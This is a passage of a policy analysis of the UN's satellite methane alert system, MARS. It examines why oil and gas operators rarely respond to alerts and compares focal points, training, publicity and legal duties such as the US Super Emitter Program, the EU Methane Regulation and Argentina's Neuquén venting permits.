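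Most supporters of a treaty cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 2016 its members extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. *Methane Discussion Paper* (2025), from the American climate policy institute C2ES, recommends exploring whether a similar framework is feasible for methane. Burnette (2026), in *Fossil Fuel Methane Primer*, written for IGSD, argues that the urgency of the problem, proven solutions and growing political consensus all support a binding agreement. Some environmentalists who work on methane are wary of the long diplomacy a new treaty would need, according to Insurance Journal's *World Is Off Course on Pledge to Slash Heat-Trapping Methane* (2025).

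The Montreal Protocol also supports the case for practical help. At COP30, Brazil and the United Kingdom launched a programme to set up national government units for methane and similar pollutants, modelled on the protocol's "Ozone Units". Seven countries will share the first $25 million. The protocol gave countries both obligations and staff to carry them out, so its success doesn't show whether methane alerts go unanswered for lack of obligations or lack of staff.

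Laurent Fabius, who presided over the 2015 conference that adopted the Paris Agreement, has proposed a methane treaty, an extension of the European Union's methane rules, or both. A treaty might not get alerts answered, though. It would bind governments, and unless it specifically covered alerts, a government could accept a national emissions target and still ignore IMEO's emails. The IEA recommends a more direct remedy in national law, which is to give at least one focal point in each country the power to make operators reply, explain a release and act on it. It suggests that governments could adopt its procedure as a regulation under their existing oil and gas laws.

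### Releases that leave little to fix

Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues acknowledge that IMEO has confirmed few mitigated sources compared with the number of alerts it has sent. They explain that, according to the replies so far, most of the plumes came from short releases that the rules allowed, during either planned work or emergencies. Other operators have made only temporary repairs, or need months or years to make permanent ones. In late 2025, for instance, Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, was still studying what new infrastructure it would need to stop a persistent source in the Gulf of Mexico.

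Much of the apparent failure could therefore come from the way MARS works. The satellites can't distinguish a neglected leak from a permitted release, and an operator that has finished the work before the alert arrives may see no reason to reply. Others may have repaired a leak without telling anyone. If such cases are common, the 13 per cent response rate is a poor measure of how many leaks operators are ignoring.

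IMEO's scientists offer this argument to explain why few sources have been fixed, but it explains the lack of replies less well. A permitted release needs no repair, but a one-line reply saying it was permitted would still count as a response. To explain the silence, one also has to assume that people seldom reply when they have nothing to fix, which is plausible.

The evidence also comes only from operators and governments that replied, covering about 11 per cent of the sources. Suppose that half of all sources were brief, permitted releases and half were neglected leaks, and that operators replied to alerts about 20 per cent of the releases but only 5 per cent of the leaks, because leaks are more embarrassing. The overall response rate would be 12.5 per cent, close to the real one, but 80 per cent of the replies would describe permitted releases, which made up only half of the sources.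 The bias could also run the other way if operators reply mainly when they have a repair to report.

Some short releases are also symptoms of a lasting fault. UNEP describes a flare in Iraq that keeps going out because its stack is damaged. Workers relight it after each alert, so every release may be brief while the problem continues. Alerts about planned releases can be useful too. After an alert about maintenance work in the Middle East, one member of OGMP 2.0 wrote guidelines for its staff on how to avoid similar emissions.

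UNEP's public message is hard to reconcile with its scientists' account. In its 2025 report, UNEP described the more than 900 sources without a response as places where near-term action could eliminate emissions. If most of them had been brief, permitted releases, near-term action could eliminate much less.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different outcomes when a government appoints a focal point, when a law requires operators to reply, and when satellites observe the same sources again.

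| Event | If governments lack capacity | If the missing element is a legal duty | If most releases are brief or permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country names a focal point | Replies increase, and increase further with training | Replies increase much only if the focal point can compel operators | Replies increase, but most describe releases that are already over |
| A law requires operators to reply | Little changes until trained staff can apply it | Replies jump when enforcement begins and drop if it ends | Replies jump, but emissions barely fall |
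| Satellites observe the sources again | Sources with a reply have stopped more often than those without | Sources persist unless an authority can order a repair | Most sources have stopped, with or without a reply |

Governments that already want to act are probably more likely to appoint a focal point, so comparing countries with and without one isn't enough to test the prediction about contacts. Comparing the same country before and after the appointment is a better test. If having a contact makes the difference, replies should start to increase soon after the appointment, even without a change in the law. If willingness explains both the appointment and the replies, replies may already have been increasing. The result is harder to interpret when the focal point is inside a national oil company, because the company may only be answering for its own sites.

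Laws also differ in what they require. A limit on venting might change how an operator works, but a duty to reply need not, so a country could reach a 100 per cent response rate through a reporting law and emit as much as before. The clearest evidence that a legal duty matters would be a jump in replies from companies covered by a new law, with no similar jump among companies in the same country that the law doesn't cover.

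Follow-up observations can also mislead if a source emits only some of the time. An unrepaired source that emits 30 per cent of the time has a 70 per cent chance of looking clean at the next clear view, and about a 17 per cent chance of looking clean in all of five independent views. A fair comparison of sources with and without a reply therefore needs many observations of each, and has to match sources that emitted about equally often before the alert.

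## Whether contacts, training and publicity are enough

The best evidence that alerts go unanswered because no one is assigned to answer them comes from the IEA's comparison between countries. In countries with a focal point, nearly a third of sources get a response, compared with 2 per cent in the 14 alerted countries without one. The IEA concludes that naming a focal point clearly raises the response rate and should be every government's first step.

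### Cause or selection

Appointing a focal point could well get alerts answered. Without one, an alert goes to a diplomat, whereas many focal points work at the national oil company, which runs the site or knows who does.

But governments that intend to answer alerts are also the most likely to name a focal point, so governments with and without one probably differed from the start. Some of the response rates may be based on only one or two alerts.

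Response rates also vary widely among countries that have focal points. Baker (2026), in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane 'super-emitters' since 2023*, reports 2025 rates of 100 per cent for Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, 21 per cent for Turkmenistan and 2 per cent for the United States. The United States received alerts about 350 sources, more than any other country, so its rate amounts to about seven sources. All five countries were on UNEP's October 2025 list of those with a focal point, and 26 American companies could also get alerts directly because they belonged to OGMP 2.0.

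Turkmenistan comes closest to a before-and-after case. By the end of September 2024, IMEO had received information on only 15 plumes worldwide. Even if all 15 had been in Turkmenistan, the country would have answered on less than 4 per cent of its 388 plumes. Its 21 per cent response rate in 2025 is therefore a real improvement, although the earlier figure is for plumes and the later one for sources. A focal point may have caused the improvement, but so may IMEO's switch to alerts by source or its closer contact with governments, both of which came in the same year.

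Separating these causes would require the date each government named its focal point and the dates of every alert and reply. Governments that named one later could then serve as a comparison group for those that named one earlier. UNEP's list of focal points has no dates, but its public file records feedback on each plume since late 2024, so the naming dates are the main thing missing for governments that joined after that. The number of subnational focal points rose from six to nine between October 2025 and early 2026, which should give at least three cases to study.

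Only governments with many alerts would be informative. A government with 40 alerted sources a year would respond on about one of them at a 2 per cent response rate and about 13 at a 33 per cent rate, a difference that chance would almost never produce. A government with three alerts has a 30 per cent chance of answering none even if its true response rate is 33 per cent.

UNEP's published response rates for each country are a poor substitute for dated replies because they can make a sudden change look gradual. UNEP divides the number of sources with a response by the number of sources in alerts over a rolling 12 months, according to a note in New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026). A country that ignored every alert until the end of June and answered every alert from July would have a rate of about 50 per cent in December, and would reach 100 per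 cent only the following summer.

### A focal point in every country

Suppose that the whole gap between the two groups is the work of focal points. The worldwide rate then depends on the share *f* of alerts that go to countries with one:

$$33f + 2(1 - f) = 13 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{11}{31} \approx 0.35$$

About 35 per cent of alerts would go to countries with a focal point and 65 per cent to countries without one. If every country without a focal point named one and immediately did as well as the existing group, the worldwide response rate would rise from 13 to about 33 per cent, compared with UNEP's 2030 goal of 80 per cent. If focal points explain only half of the gap between the two groups, the countries that newly named one would reach about 17.5 per cent and the worldwide rate would be about 23 per cent.

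The inputs don't quite match, because the 33 and 2 per cent are shares of sources, while UNEP describes the 13 per cent as a share of alerts. Earthworks' *Big Oil's Big Methane Is Still a Big Problem* quotes an IEA finding that the United States accounts for about 10 per cent of the oil and gas events that MARS has tracked since 2022. But the country's 350 sources are probably between a quarter and a third of all sources in the 2025 alerts, so it has much more weight in a count of sources. The 35 per cent is therefore a rough estimate. The projected 33 per cent is more reliable, because it depends only on the assumption that every country would do as well as those with focal points do now.

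The calculation also leaves unclear how the IEA classified the United States. UNEP's figures from October 2025 imply that it had sent alerts about a little over 1,000 sources. Thirty-five per cent of that is about 350, which is the total for the United States alone. That leaves no room for Turkmenistan, Iraq or Algeria, which all have focal points and many leaks.

The IEA may be counting the United States among the 14 countries without a focal point. UNEP listed 25 countries with one in October 2025 and the IEA counted 24 a few months later, so at least one seems to have dropped out. Neither organisation names it, but an American departure would fit the numbers. The United States would then account for about half of the sources in the group without focal points, and the group's 2 per cent response rate would largely be the American rate. But the United States apparently had a focal point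 for most of 2025 and still hardly replied.

The other possibility is that the IEA averaged the countries' own rates. In that case the 20 alerted countries with focal points average nearly a third, but five of them (Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Oman and Yemen) have rates at or close to 100 per cent and contribute about 25 points of that average. The other 15 would average only about 10 per cent. Either way, the comparison exaggerates what a government could expect to gain just by naming a contact.

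### What the IEA wants a focal point to do

The IEA's spring 2026 guide sets the time allowed for its five steps, from opening a case to reporting to IMEO, according to how urgent the case is.

Any release above 5 tonnes an hour is Level 1, or urgent. According to the IEA, a quarter of the events that MARS has observed are that large. The official ranks smaller releases by size and by whether satellites have detected earlier plumes at the same place, so a first-time release below 1.5 tonnes an hour gets Level 3. A Level 1 case should take 30 days from start to finish. Every time limit doubles at Level 2 and triples at Level 3, for totals of 60 and 90 days. Governments can change the thresholds, and the IEA suggests that governments that receive few alerts might treat them all as urgent.

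A leak of 6 tonnes an hour, or 144 tonnes a day, is Level 1 whether or not it has happened before. The case would run as follows if everyone used all the time allowed and nobody stopped the leak.

| Days since the alert arrived | Stage completed | Methane released since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An official opens a case file and classifies the alert | 144 tonnes |
| 2 | The official confirms the operator and contacts it by phone and email | 288 tonnes |
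| 7 | The operator finds the source | 1,008 tonnes |
| 12 | The operator returns the form, with the cause and any repair or plan | 1,728 tonnes |
| 15 | The official has checked that the form is complete and convincing | 2,160 tonnes |
| 22 | Officials finish any inspection or other follow-up | 3,168 tonnes |
| 30 | The official has recorded the case and replied to IMEO | 4,320 tonnes |

If the operator repairs the leak on the day it finds the source, the total is about 1,000 tonnes instead of 4,300. The one to seven days between the satellite's pass and the alert would add between 144 and 1,008 tonnes in either case. The leak rate is also uncertain. If its standard deviation is 38 per cent, as it was for the Algerian plume, the 30-day total could easily be anywhere from 2,700 to 6,000 tonnes.

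The operator should first check its logs, recent maintenance and control system readings, and send a crew only if these don't explain the release. The source is usually inside the plume's outline or within 100 metres of its edge. The IEA also suggests that companies list their equipment in advance by how much each item could emit. Someone looking for the source of a 6-tonne-an-hour release can then ignore parts that could leak only a few kilograms an hour.

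Meeting every deadline would not guarantee a repair. The form can be used to report that the operator needs a planned shutdown or new equipment, and the official is then supposed to check on the plan from time to time. The IEA says the operator should "ideally" also finish the repair within the time limit, and it calls its own timelines ambitious.

The procedure also fits poorly with IMEO's publication schedule. After 30 days, IMEO publishes each detection and whether anyone has replied. An official who keeps exactly to the Level 1 schedule replies on the day of publication, but one who keeps exactly to the Level 3 schedule would appear on the public website as unresponsive for two months, unless they sent IMEO something earlier. The IEA could fix this by moving a short first reply to IMEO to the start of the procedure.

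A country that receives many alerts will have many cases open at once. If a quarter of cases are Level 1, half Level 2 and a quarter Level 3, and each takes the full time for its level, the average case stays open for 60 days. A country with 350 alerted sources a year would then have about 58 cases open at any moment, and one with eight would usually have one or two. One conscientious person could manage the smaller caseload alongside another job. The larger one would need an office, a current register of sites and operators, and companies that respond when contacted. The IEA recommends that governments require or ask companies to report the location and manager of each site and name someone to receive alerts.

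The IEA based the guide on the experience of countries that had already answered alerts. The guide is too new for a full year of response rates to show whether it helps countries that had not.

### Simple repairs and training

In two of UNEP's cases, repairs took little equipment. In one of them, in Kazakhstan, an alert went to a subsidiary of an OGMP 2.0 member. The crew searched the site by looking, listening and smelling, then put soap foam, which bubbles where gas escapes, on suspect parts. They found a leaking valve and replaced it, and the emission stopped.

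In Yemen, UNEP gave the national oil company the coordinates of the plumes, and the company's staff inspected the sites without methane detectors. They found that several leaking valves together caused one large release. According to the IEA, they repaired or replaced some of the valves with what they had, which reduced the emissions, and began looking for resources to fix the rest. At one particularly persistent source, the company has replaced more than 50 valves, but many others still leak. Where repairs failed, it has sometimes shut down a field temporarily.

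It isn't so surprising that these crews managed without instruments. A leak of one tonne an hour releases about 280 grams of gas a second, and a crew that knows where to look can probably hear it. The hard part was picking out one site among thousands, and the satellite had already done that. But both cases come from UNEP's own collection of successes, so they don't show how often soap and spare valves are enough.

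Some leaks take much more to fix. IMEO detected a leaking gas pipeline near Al-Akkas in Iraq on 17 April 2025, and the operator had to dig it up. The operator blamed logistical and operational problems for the delay and finished the repair at the end of May. Pipelines cause almost 40 per cent of the emissions from about 200 highly persistent oil and gas sources that the satellite Tanager-1 identified, according to the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026).

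UNEP also offers training, which nearly 2,000 engineers, managers, regulators and policymakers in almost 40 countries had taken by October 2025. Only about 300 of them took it in 2025, so roughly 1,700 had been trained by the end of 2024, when about 1 per cent of alerts were getting a response. The rate then rose to 12 per cent in a year that added relatively few trainees. General training is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise, though it may still be useful, since its effects may take time and most trainees probably never handle an alert. Help with answering alerts in particular is a better candidate. Down To Earth's *Only 1 per cent methane emissions alerts to governments and companies* reported that some countries had asked for that kind of help by November 2024.

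Training can remove only some of the obstacles. According to the IEA, some companies leave cheap repairs undone because they underestimate their leaks, don't know the solutions or lack skilled staff, and training can help with these problems. The IEA also lists obstacles that training wouldn't remove. The company that owns the equipment may not own the gas and so gains little by saving it, managers may prefer to spend money on bigger projects, or there may be no pipeline or customer for the captured gas.

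### Publishing rates and naming sites

By publishing response rates, UNEP may do more to preserve high rates than to raise low ones. A government with a 95 per cent rate has a good record to protect, but one with a 2 per cent rate, like the United States, has little to lose by ignoring another alert.

In April 2026 UNEP published the locations of the world's 50 largest methane sources. It argues that a source becomes "harder to ignore" once the public can see exactly where it is. The largest was probably a landfill in Chile, which releases methane equivalent to an estimated 2.87 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Down To Earth's *UN methane alert system expanded to coal and waste sectors* (2026) reported that the top three included one other landfill, in India.

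| Type of site | Number in the top 50 | Largest national group |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mines | 22 | China, 19 |
| Oil and gas | 17 | Turkmenistan, 11 |
| Waste | 11 | Not given |

The list can't yet explain the response rate. Before that week, MARS had sent alerts only about oil and gas, so 33 of the 50 sites had never been part of the system. Most of the other 17 were in Turkmenistan, so Turkmenistan's response rate over the following year is worth watching. Baker reports that six sources, three of them in Turkmenistan, stopped emitting in 2026 after alerts, but they stopped before UNEP published the list.

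Baker also asked two companies for comment. Eni, the lead operator of an Iraqi oilfield where a very large flare had stopped releasing methane, didn't confirm the details but said it was looking for leaks there and working with UNEP. Urbaser, whose subsidiary runs a landfill very close to the coordinates of the Chilean source, didn't reply. Eni is a member of OGMP 2.0 and had dealt with UNEP for years, so its answer may owe more to that relationship than to the publicity.

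A cleaner test would compare the sites ranked just inside the top 50 with those just outside it. The 48th site emits about as much as the 53rd, but only the 48th is listed. If publicity works, leaks at the listed sites should be repaired faster over the next year or two. Ten or so sites on each side would be enough to reveal a large effect, though probably not a modest one.

### The 80 per cent campaign

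When UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies launched their campaign for an 80 per cent response rate on 23 June 2026, they offered training, help for national oil companies and more usable data. They announced neither a budget nor a list of countries to receive help.

By 12 November, Azerbaijan, Canada, Iraq and Libya had reached that level, according to Business News This Week. That was quick, and it is a large change for Iraq, since IMEO had received replies on only 15 plumes worldwide by September 2024.

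The timing makes it hard to credit the campaign with most of this. Only 142 days, or 39 per cent of a year, passed between the two announcements. If alerts arrive evenly and UNEP still uses a 12-month window, a country that answered nothing before the campaign and everything after it would have reached 39 per cent by November. To reach 80 per cent, it must also have answered on about two-thirds of the sources from before the campaign. Either its officials were already replying to most alerts, or they went back and answered old ones. The campaign could have encouraged those late replies, and because UNEP counts sources, one reply could cover a site with several alerts.

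Three of the four, Azerbaijan, Iraq and Libya, appear to have started earlier. By October 2025 all three had focal points, Iraqi operators had explained two pipeline leaks to IMEO, and an OGMP 2.0 member had passed on explanations for two releases in Libya. Canada was not on the list of focal points at that time, but it helps fund IMEO and lead the Global Methane Pledge, and it co-hosted the meeting at which UNEP announced the new figures. It therefore had a strong reason to raise its rate before the meeting. If that was its motive, the public benchmark worked, but on a government that was already among UNEP's closest supporters.

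The size of each country's increase also matters, because a rise from 78 to 81 per cent counts as a new success just as a rise from 10 to 90 does. Anyone who saved UNEP's monthly files for June and November can check how much each country rose. If the four countries were already rising just as fast before June, the campaign added little.

The world as a whole is much further from the goal. The worldwide rate would have to rise by about 15 percentage points a year to go from 13 per cent in mid-2026 to 80 per cent by the end of 2030. It rose by about one point between October 2025 and June 2026. UNEP may mean 80 per cent as a target for each country it helps, in which case it can keep adding countries to its list without getting near 80 per cent worldwide.

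UNEP can't reach an 80 per cent response rate worldwide unless American operators start answering its alerts, or the United States comes to make up a much smaller share of the sources. If the alerts in 2025 covered about 1,000 sources, the 350 American ones were about a third of them. If every other country answered on every source while the United States stayed at 2 per cent, the worldwide rate would be about 66 per cent. Even if the 2025 alerts had covered all 1,500 or so sources that IMEO had ever reported by early 2026, the rate would be about 77 per cent.

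The campaign is not well suited to that problem. It makes sense for UNEP to concentrate on national oil companies, which produce half of the world's oil and gas, but the United States has none. Its operators are private companies, and a lack of training is unlikely to be why they don't respond.

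## Whether a legal duty makes operators answer

In 2024 the US government wrote a rule that would have made those private operators answer. When an approved outside group reported a large methane release to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the operator would have had to investigate and write back within 15 days. The EPA has since postponed this duty and proposed to abolish it, so there is no national response rate under a legal duty to compare with the 2 per cent that MARS gets from the United States.

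Other governments have tied operators down in different ways, and only some of their rules depend on anyone sending an alert.

| Scheme | What sets it off | What the operator must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | An alert from IMEO | Nothing | Sending alerts since its 2023 pilot |
| US Super Emitter Program | An EPA notice about a release of at least 100 kg an hour | Start investigating within 5 days, report within 15 | Due to start in January 2027, but the EPA has proposed to repeal it |
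| California | A notice from the state regulator about a plume | Inspect the site and report back | Applies to oil and gas sites |
| EU Methane Regulation, sites in the EU | Nothing, as the duty is permanent | Measure emissions, look for leaks and repair them | Adopted in 2024, with duties phasing in |
| EU Methane Regulation, releases abroad | A very large release outside the EU | Nothing, as the EU asks the government for information | Due to be set up in 2026 |
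| Neuquén province, Argentina | Venting without a permit | Get a permit or stop venting | In force |

### The American programme

The Super Emitter Program is part of an EPA rule on methane from oil and gas sites, which the agency published on 8 March 2024. It covers releases of at least 100 kilograms an hour. To report one, a company or non-profit group needs EPA certification and must use approved remote sensing, for example from a satellite or an aircraft. The EPA reviews the report and notifies the owner or operator of the site. According to the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2025* (2025), the operator then has five days to begin an investigation and 15 days to report the result, including the source if found. An operator that ignored the notice would break the Clean Air Act, which allows civil penalties of more than $100,000 a day.

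A fine of that size could work even if the EPA rarely imposed it. Suppose investigating and reporting costs an operator $5,000, and the EPA fines one silent operator in a hundred for being 30 days late, at $100,000 a day. Ignoring an alert then costs $30,000 on average, six times as much as replying. But if operators believe the EPA will never fine anyone, they will expect silence to cost them nothing. The cost and the odds are invented, but the example suggests the chance of enforcement matters more than the size of the fine.

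A report under the programme would have been much like a response to MARS. The programme requires the operator to investigate and explain, while any duty to repair comes from other parts of the rule, which set standards for particular kinds of equipment. Even perfect compliance would therefore have shown only that operators answer when the law requires them to.

The duty to report to the EPA might not have changed UNEP's figures either. It doesn't require operators to report to IMEO, which can count only the information it receives. Unless the EPA passed the reports on, the American response rate to MARS could have stayed at 2 per cent even if every operator obeyed the law. A country that adopts a similar duty would also need to have its focal point send operators' answers to IMEO.

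Texas, its environmental regulator and the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in the state, challenged the whole rule in court on the day the EPA published it, in the State of Texas' *Petition for Review* (2024). The EPA also received several petitions to reconsider the rule, according to its background page, *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2026).

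After the change of administration, the EPA's new head, Lee Zeldin, announced in March 2025 that he would reconsider the 2024 rule. On 31 July the agency published *Extension of Deadlines in Standards of Performance* (2025), an interim rule that delayed several parts of it, including the Super Emitter Program. Ten environmental groups challenged the delay in court the same day, in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Petition for Review* (2025). In December 2025 the EPA replaced the interim rule with a final one.

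After delaying the programme, the EPA opened comment on 29 October 2026 on a proposal to rescind it and loosen other parts of the rule (National Law Review, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Oil and Gas Methane and VOC Regulations*, 2026). The comment period runs to 16 December. Until the EPA makes the repeal final, the programme is still due to start in January 2027, 34 months after the rule was published.

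The two sides disagree about cost. Groom reports in *US Set to Roll Back Methane Leak Controls* (Reuters) that the EPA expects rescinding the programme to save $45 billion a year. That is hard to believe for a duty to investigate and fill in a report. If the programme produced 10,000 notices a year, each would have to cost operators $4.5 million. The figure may cover the whole package of changes, or many years of savings. In KJZZ's *Trump administration wants to remove regulations on a super planet-heating gas* (2026), Jon Goldstein of the Environmental Defense Fund argues that operators can recover much of the cost of controlling methane by selling the gas they capture.

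The same report has the strongest argument for letting outsiders start the process. Paasha Mahdavi, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, points out that large leaks are hard to see and that the government needs other people to tell it when someone is breaking the law. MARS could supply such tips, but the EPA would have to be willing to act on them. The 2 per cent response rate in 2025 doesn't show whether a legal duty makes operators answer, because American operators had no working obligation to answer satellite reports then.

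### California's notices

A federal repeal would not cancel state rules. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, notifies operators when satellite data from the non-profit Carbon Mapper shows methane coming from their sites. The state's methane rules for oil and gas require operators who get such a notice to inspect the site and report what they find. In earlier years, the board sent similar notices after aircraft surveys, but operators could choose whether to act on them.

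This makes California the closest thing to a controlled comparison for MARS. Its regulator and industry were largely the same before and after the duty took effect, so a rise in the share of notices that operators answered would be better evidence of the duty's effect than any comparison between countries. A rise in repairs would be better still, because a duty to inspect almost guarantees a reply.

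Unlike MARS alerts, the earlier, voluntary notices came from a body that could inspect the same companies and fine them for breaking other rules, so operators had good reason to cooperate even when a response was optional. A high voluntary response rate in California would therefore show what a regulator's request can achieve, and an email from the United Nations would probably achieve less. Aircraft can also detect smaller leaks than satellites can, and these may be easier to fix, which further complicates the comparison.

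Companies may handle all these messages in the same way. The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), a group of large producers, wrote its *Satellite Methane Detection Response Playbook* (2025) for alerts from MARS, Carbon Mapper's public website and local regulators. If a company has to train staff to answer one regulator, answering IMEO as well takes little extra work. A legal duty in one place could therefore raise response rates elsewhere. The low American response rate in 2025 shows little sign of this, but a California rule would bind only operators with sites in the state. The test would be whether those operators answer MARS more often than their competitors.

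### Europe's rules at home and abroad

The EU Methane Regulation requires operators inside the EU to measure emissions source by source, including at sites they part-own but don't run, to search for leaks on a regular schedule and to repair what they find. They must normally make a first attempt at repair within five days of finding a leak, and they have 30 days to finish. The regulation also restricts flaring and venting, which is the release of unburned gas. Member states' authorities carry out inspections and set the penalties, which can include fines tied to a company's turnover.

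The duties in the EU regulation apply whether or not a satellite detects a leak, so they can cover leaks that are under cloud or far too small for satellites to detect. An alert about a site in the EU only shows the authorities where an operator may already be failing in its duty. But operators do most of the searching themselves, so a company that searches badly may go unnoticed until someone else spots the plume.

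Outside the EU, the regulation calls for the European Commission to monitor very large releases and contact the governments concerned. The Commission can ask what caused a release and what the government is doing about it, but it can't order an operator in Algeria or Turkmenistan to act or require the government to reply. In that respect the arrangement resembles MARS. The deadline for setting up the mechanism fell in 2026, but it isn't clear whether the Commission has begun sending requests.

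The EU has a stronger means of influence as a buyer. According to the IEA, oil, gas and coal sold in the EU from 2030 will have to meet a limit on methane intensity, the amount of methane released relative to output. A single large leak could put a field over any strict limit. A leak of five tonnes an hour releases 43,800 tonnes in a year, more than 4 per cent of the output of a field that sells a million tonnes of gas a year. An exporter would then have a commercial reason to act on an alert and to prove that the leak had been repaired.

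### An inspection in Neuquén

The best-documented case of an alert that led to enforcement is in Argentina. IMEO notified the authorities of a large release in Neuquén, a province in Patagonia where companies need a permit to vent gas. The IEA describes the case in its guide for governments but does not give the date or name the company.

Provincial officials went to the site. They found that the company had vented gas without burning it, which contradicted its first reports. They then asked it to do three things:

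- Within two days, submit proper authorisation for venting.
- Within ten days, stop venting unburned gas, and upgrade the facility and its processes so that it would no longer vent at all.
- Within ten days, install and switch on a remote ignition system for the burn pit, where the site burns unwanted gas.

When the province contacted the company, the company also sent feedback to IMEO and promised to carry out maintenance. Within a few weeks of the detection and the alert, satellite images showed the flare burning and no methane plume. IMEO has continued to watch the site.

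The IEA writes that the officials "requested" these steps, and it mentions no fine. But a company that couldn't show a permit would have found it hard to refuse. The IEA doesn't name the law behind the permit. It is probably provincial law 2175, which is described in *La regulación del metano vinculada a los combustibles fósiles en Argentina* (2025) by AAdeAA, Argentina's association of environmental lawyers. The law allows an oil well to release one cubic metre of gas for each cubic metre of oil. A company that exceeds the limit without authorisation pays a monthly charge, which since the end of 2001 has been 500 per cent of the average price of gas in the province. It must also report every kind of release to the air, and can be fined if it doesn't. CCSI (2025), a research centre at Columbia University, describes the consequences of exceeding the province's limits as hefty.

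The charge gives companies a strong reason to capture gas if the province is likely to detect venting. A company that vents gas worth $100 loses the $100 and, if caught venting without authorisation, owes another $500. If the province catches one such release in 20, venting costs the company an average of $125, hardly more than the gas is worth. If it catches half, the average cost is $350. Satellite alerts can raise the share of releases the province catches without any change in the law.

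The outcome in this case depended on both the alert and the officials' right to enter the site and demand a permit. The permit rule had existed for more than two decades, yet the company was still venting gas without burning it. An alert alone might have produced only the company's first account, which was wrong but would have counted as a response under UNEP's definition if it had reached IMEO.

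A satellite image of a lit flare doesn't prove that the company has stopped wasting gas. If the site had been venting 5 tonnes of methane an hour and the relit flare burned 98 per cent of it, the minimum that Canada has proposed for its own operators, the remaining 100 kilograms an hour would be at about the limit of what satellites can detect. Over 20 years, the warming effect of each hour's emissions would fall by about 95 per cent, from the equivalent of 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide to about 21 tonnes, including the carbon dioxide from the flame. But the company would still be burning nearly all of the gas.

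Neuquén is one case, and the IEA wrote its account of it with IMEO's help to show governments what they could achieve. The account doesn't include how many other alerts in the province led to an inspection.

### Answers without a satellite duty

Several countries answer nearly all their alerts without anything like the American programme. One is Yemen, a country at war, where the threat of a fine probably has little effect. Another is Argentina, whose national methane rules AAdeAA calls "incipient and fragmented" and whose provinces take part in MARS voluntarily.

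Some operators have also cut emissions after an alert with no reported legal order. In June 2024 IMEO wrote to the Nigerian government and Eni about a source that UNEP believed to be a gas plant releasing more than 1.5 tonnes of methane an hour. Eni ran the site at the time. The IEA lists Nigeria among the countries where a prompt reaction to an alert reduced methane. Eni's membership of OGMP 2.0 may have helped too.

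A duty therefore isn't necessary for a high response rate, at least where alerts are few and the recipient is willing. Canada doesn't show that a duty is sufficient. It has had federal methane rules for oil and gas since 2018 but reached an 80 per cent response rate only in 2026. The rules may have helped by getting companies used to looking for leaks, but they can't explain the timing of the improvement.

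Argentina's provinces can be compared to separate the effect of a binding rule from that of a willing government. Neuquén, Chubut, Río Negro and Santa Cruz all take part in MARS, but their laws differ. A 2024 resolution in Chubut requires operators to submit an annual methane plan, including a programme for finding and repairing leaks. Neuquén has a venting law, while Río Negro and Santa Cruz have more general environmental requirements.

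Argentina answers almost every alert, so response rates would show no difference between the provinces. The time from alert to repair might show one, but the country had received fewer than 27 alerts by September 2024, so a comparison would need several years of data.

Neuquén's before-and-after record would be harder to interpret. Cholila Online (2025), an Argentine news site, reported that in April 2025 the province announced both that it had joined MARS and that oil and gas companies must report and verify their emissions. If responses improved after that, either change could be the reason. In 2024 the province had tried collecting information voluntarily, from companies' sustainability reports, but AAdeAA says the companies' methods differed so much that their figures were hard to combine. Officials made the reporting compulsory partly to get comparable data, a benefit that a response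 rate wouldn't measure.

### Authority for focal points

A government can give its focal point some power without a new methane law. The IEA suggests that governments require operators to include plans for answering MARS alerts in their existing emergency plans. Officials could review the plans and hold drills. If an operator had no good reason for failing to return its form, the official in charge could use whatever enforcement procedures local law provides.

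Without that authority, the official can only appeal to the operator's reputation. In the IEA's template email, operators are "expected" to investigate and reply in order to "demonstrate good industry practice". The wording suits a voluntary scheme, but a company that doesn't care about good practice can ignore it. A regulator could send almost the same email and cite the law that requires a reply.

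Regulators also need staff to use their legal authority. According to the IEA, checking an operator's account may take a vehicle, radios or phones, and an infrared camera that can detect methane. Neuquén's officials had to visit the site to find out that the company's first account was wrong. A ministry that can't afford such visits may accept whatever the operator writes.

The IEA also recommends that governments promise not to disclose confidential business information from the forms, so that operators are less reluctant to file them. An operator may be more honest about a failed valve if competitors and journalists won't read about it. But withholding more of the explanation makes it harder for outsiders to check. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the cause, the repair date and any inspection result, and keep commercial details private. Satellite images would still show whether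 the plume came back.

### Laws that governments don't apply

The American programme shows how easily a new government can undo a duty. A duty can also remain in law and achieve little. AAdeAA compares three South American countries with policies to restrict flaring. Between 2013 and 2023, the volume of gas flared fell by 10 per cent in Brazil, rose by about 60 per cent in Argentina and almost doubled in Ecuador.

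These totals depend on oil production as well as enforcement, because companies that produce more oil tend to have more unwanted gas. In Argentina, production from the Vaca Muerta shale field grew fast, and CCSI describes the local gas pipelines as close to full. Flaring might have risen even more without the rules, but restrictions alone aren't enough, especially when companies have no pipeline to take the gas away.

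Argentina also has a 2023 national programme that requires companies to submit five-year plans for measuring and reducing fugitive emissions (unintended leaks). According to AAdeAA, by October 2025 the government still hadn't issued the detailed regulations the programme needs.

The IEA estimates that governments' pledges would cut global methane emissions from oil and gas by about 55 per cent by 2030, but that the detailed policies behind those pledges would achieve a cut of only about 25 per cent. It argues that three well-tested measures, limits on flaring and venting, regular leak searches and equipment standards, could together more than halve these emissions if every country adopted them. Such rules don't require extensive measurement systems, so a government could begin without satellite data.

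A rule that bans old, leaky equipment prevents releases that an alert could only report afterwards, which is a serious argument against concentrating on alerts. Alerts are more useful for the releases that such a rule fails to prevent, and for checking whether operators follow it. A government with limited staff would probably do best to adopt basic equipment and venting rules first, then use MARS to decide which sites to inspect.

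### State companies and their owners

A focal point inside the national oil company may be the fastest way to get an answer, but it is poorly placed to check that answer because the company is reporting on itself and the government that owns it may depend on its income.

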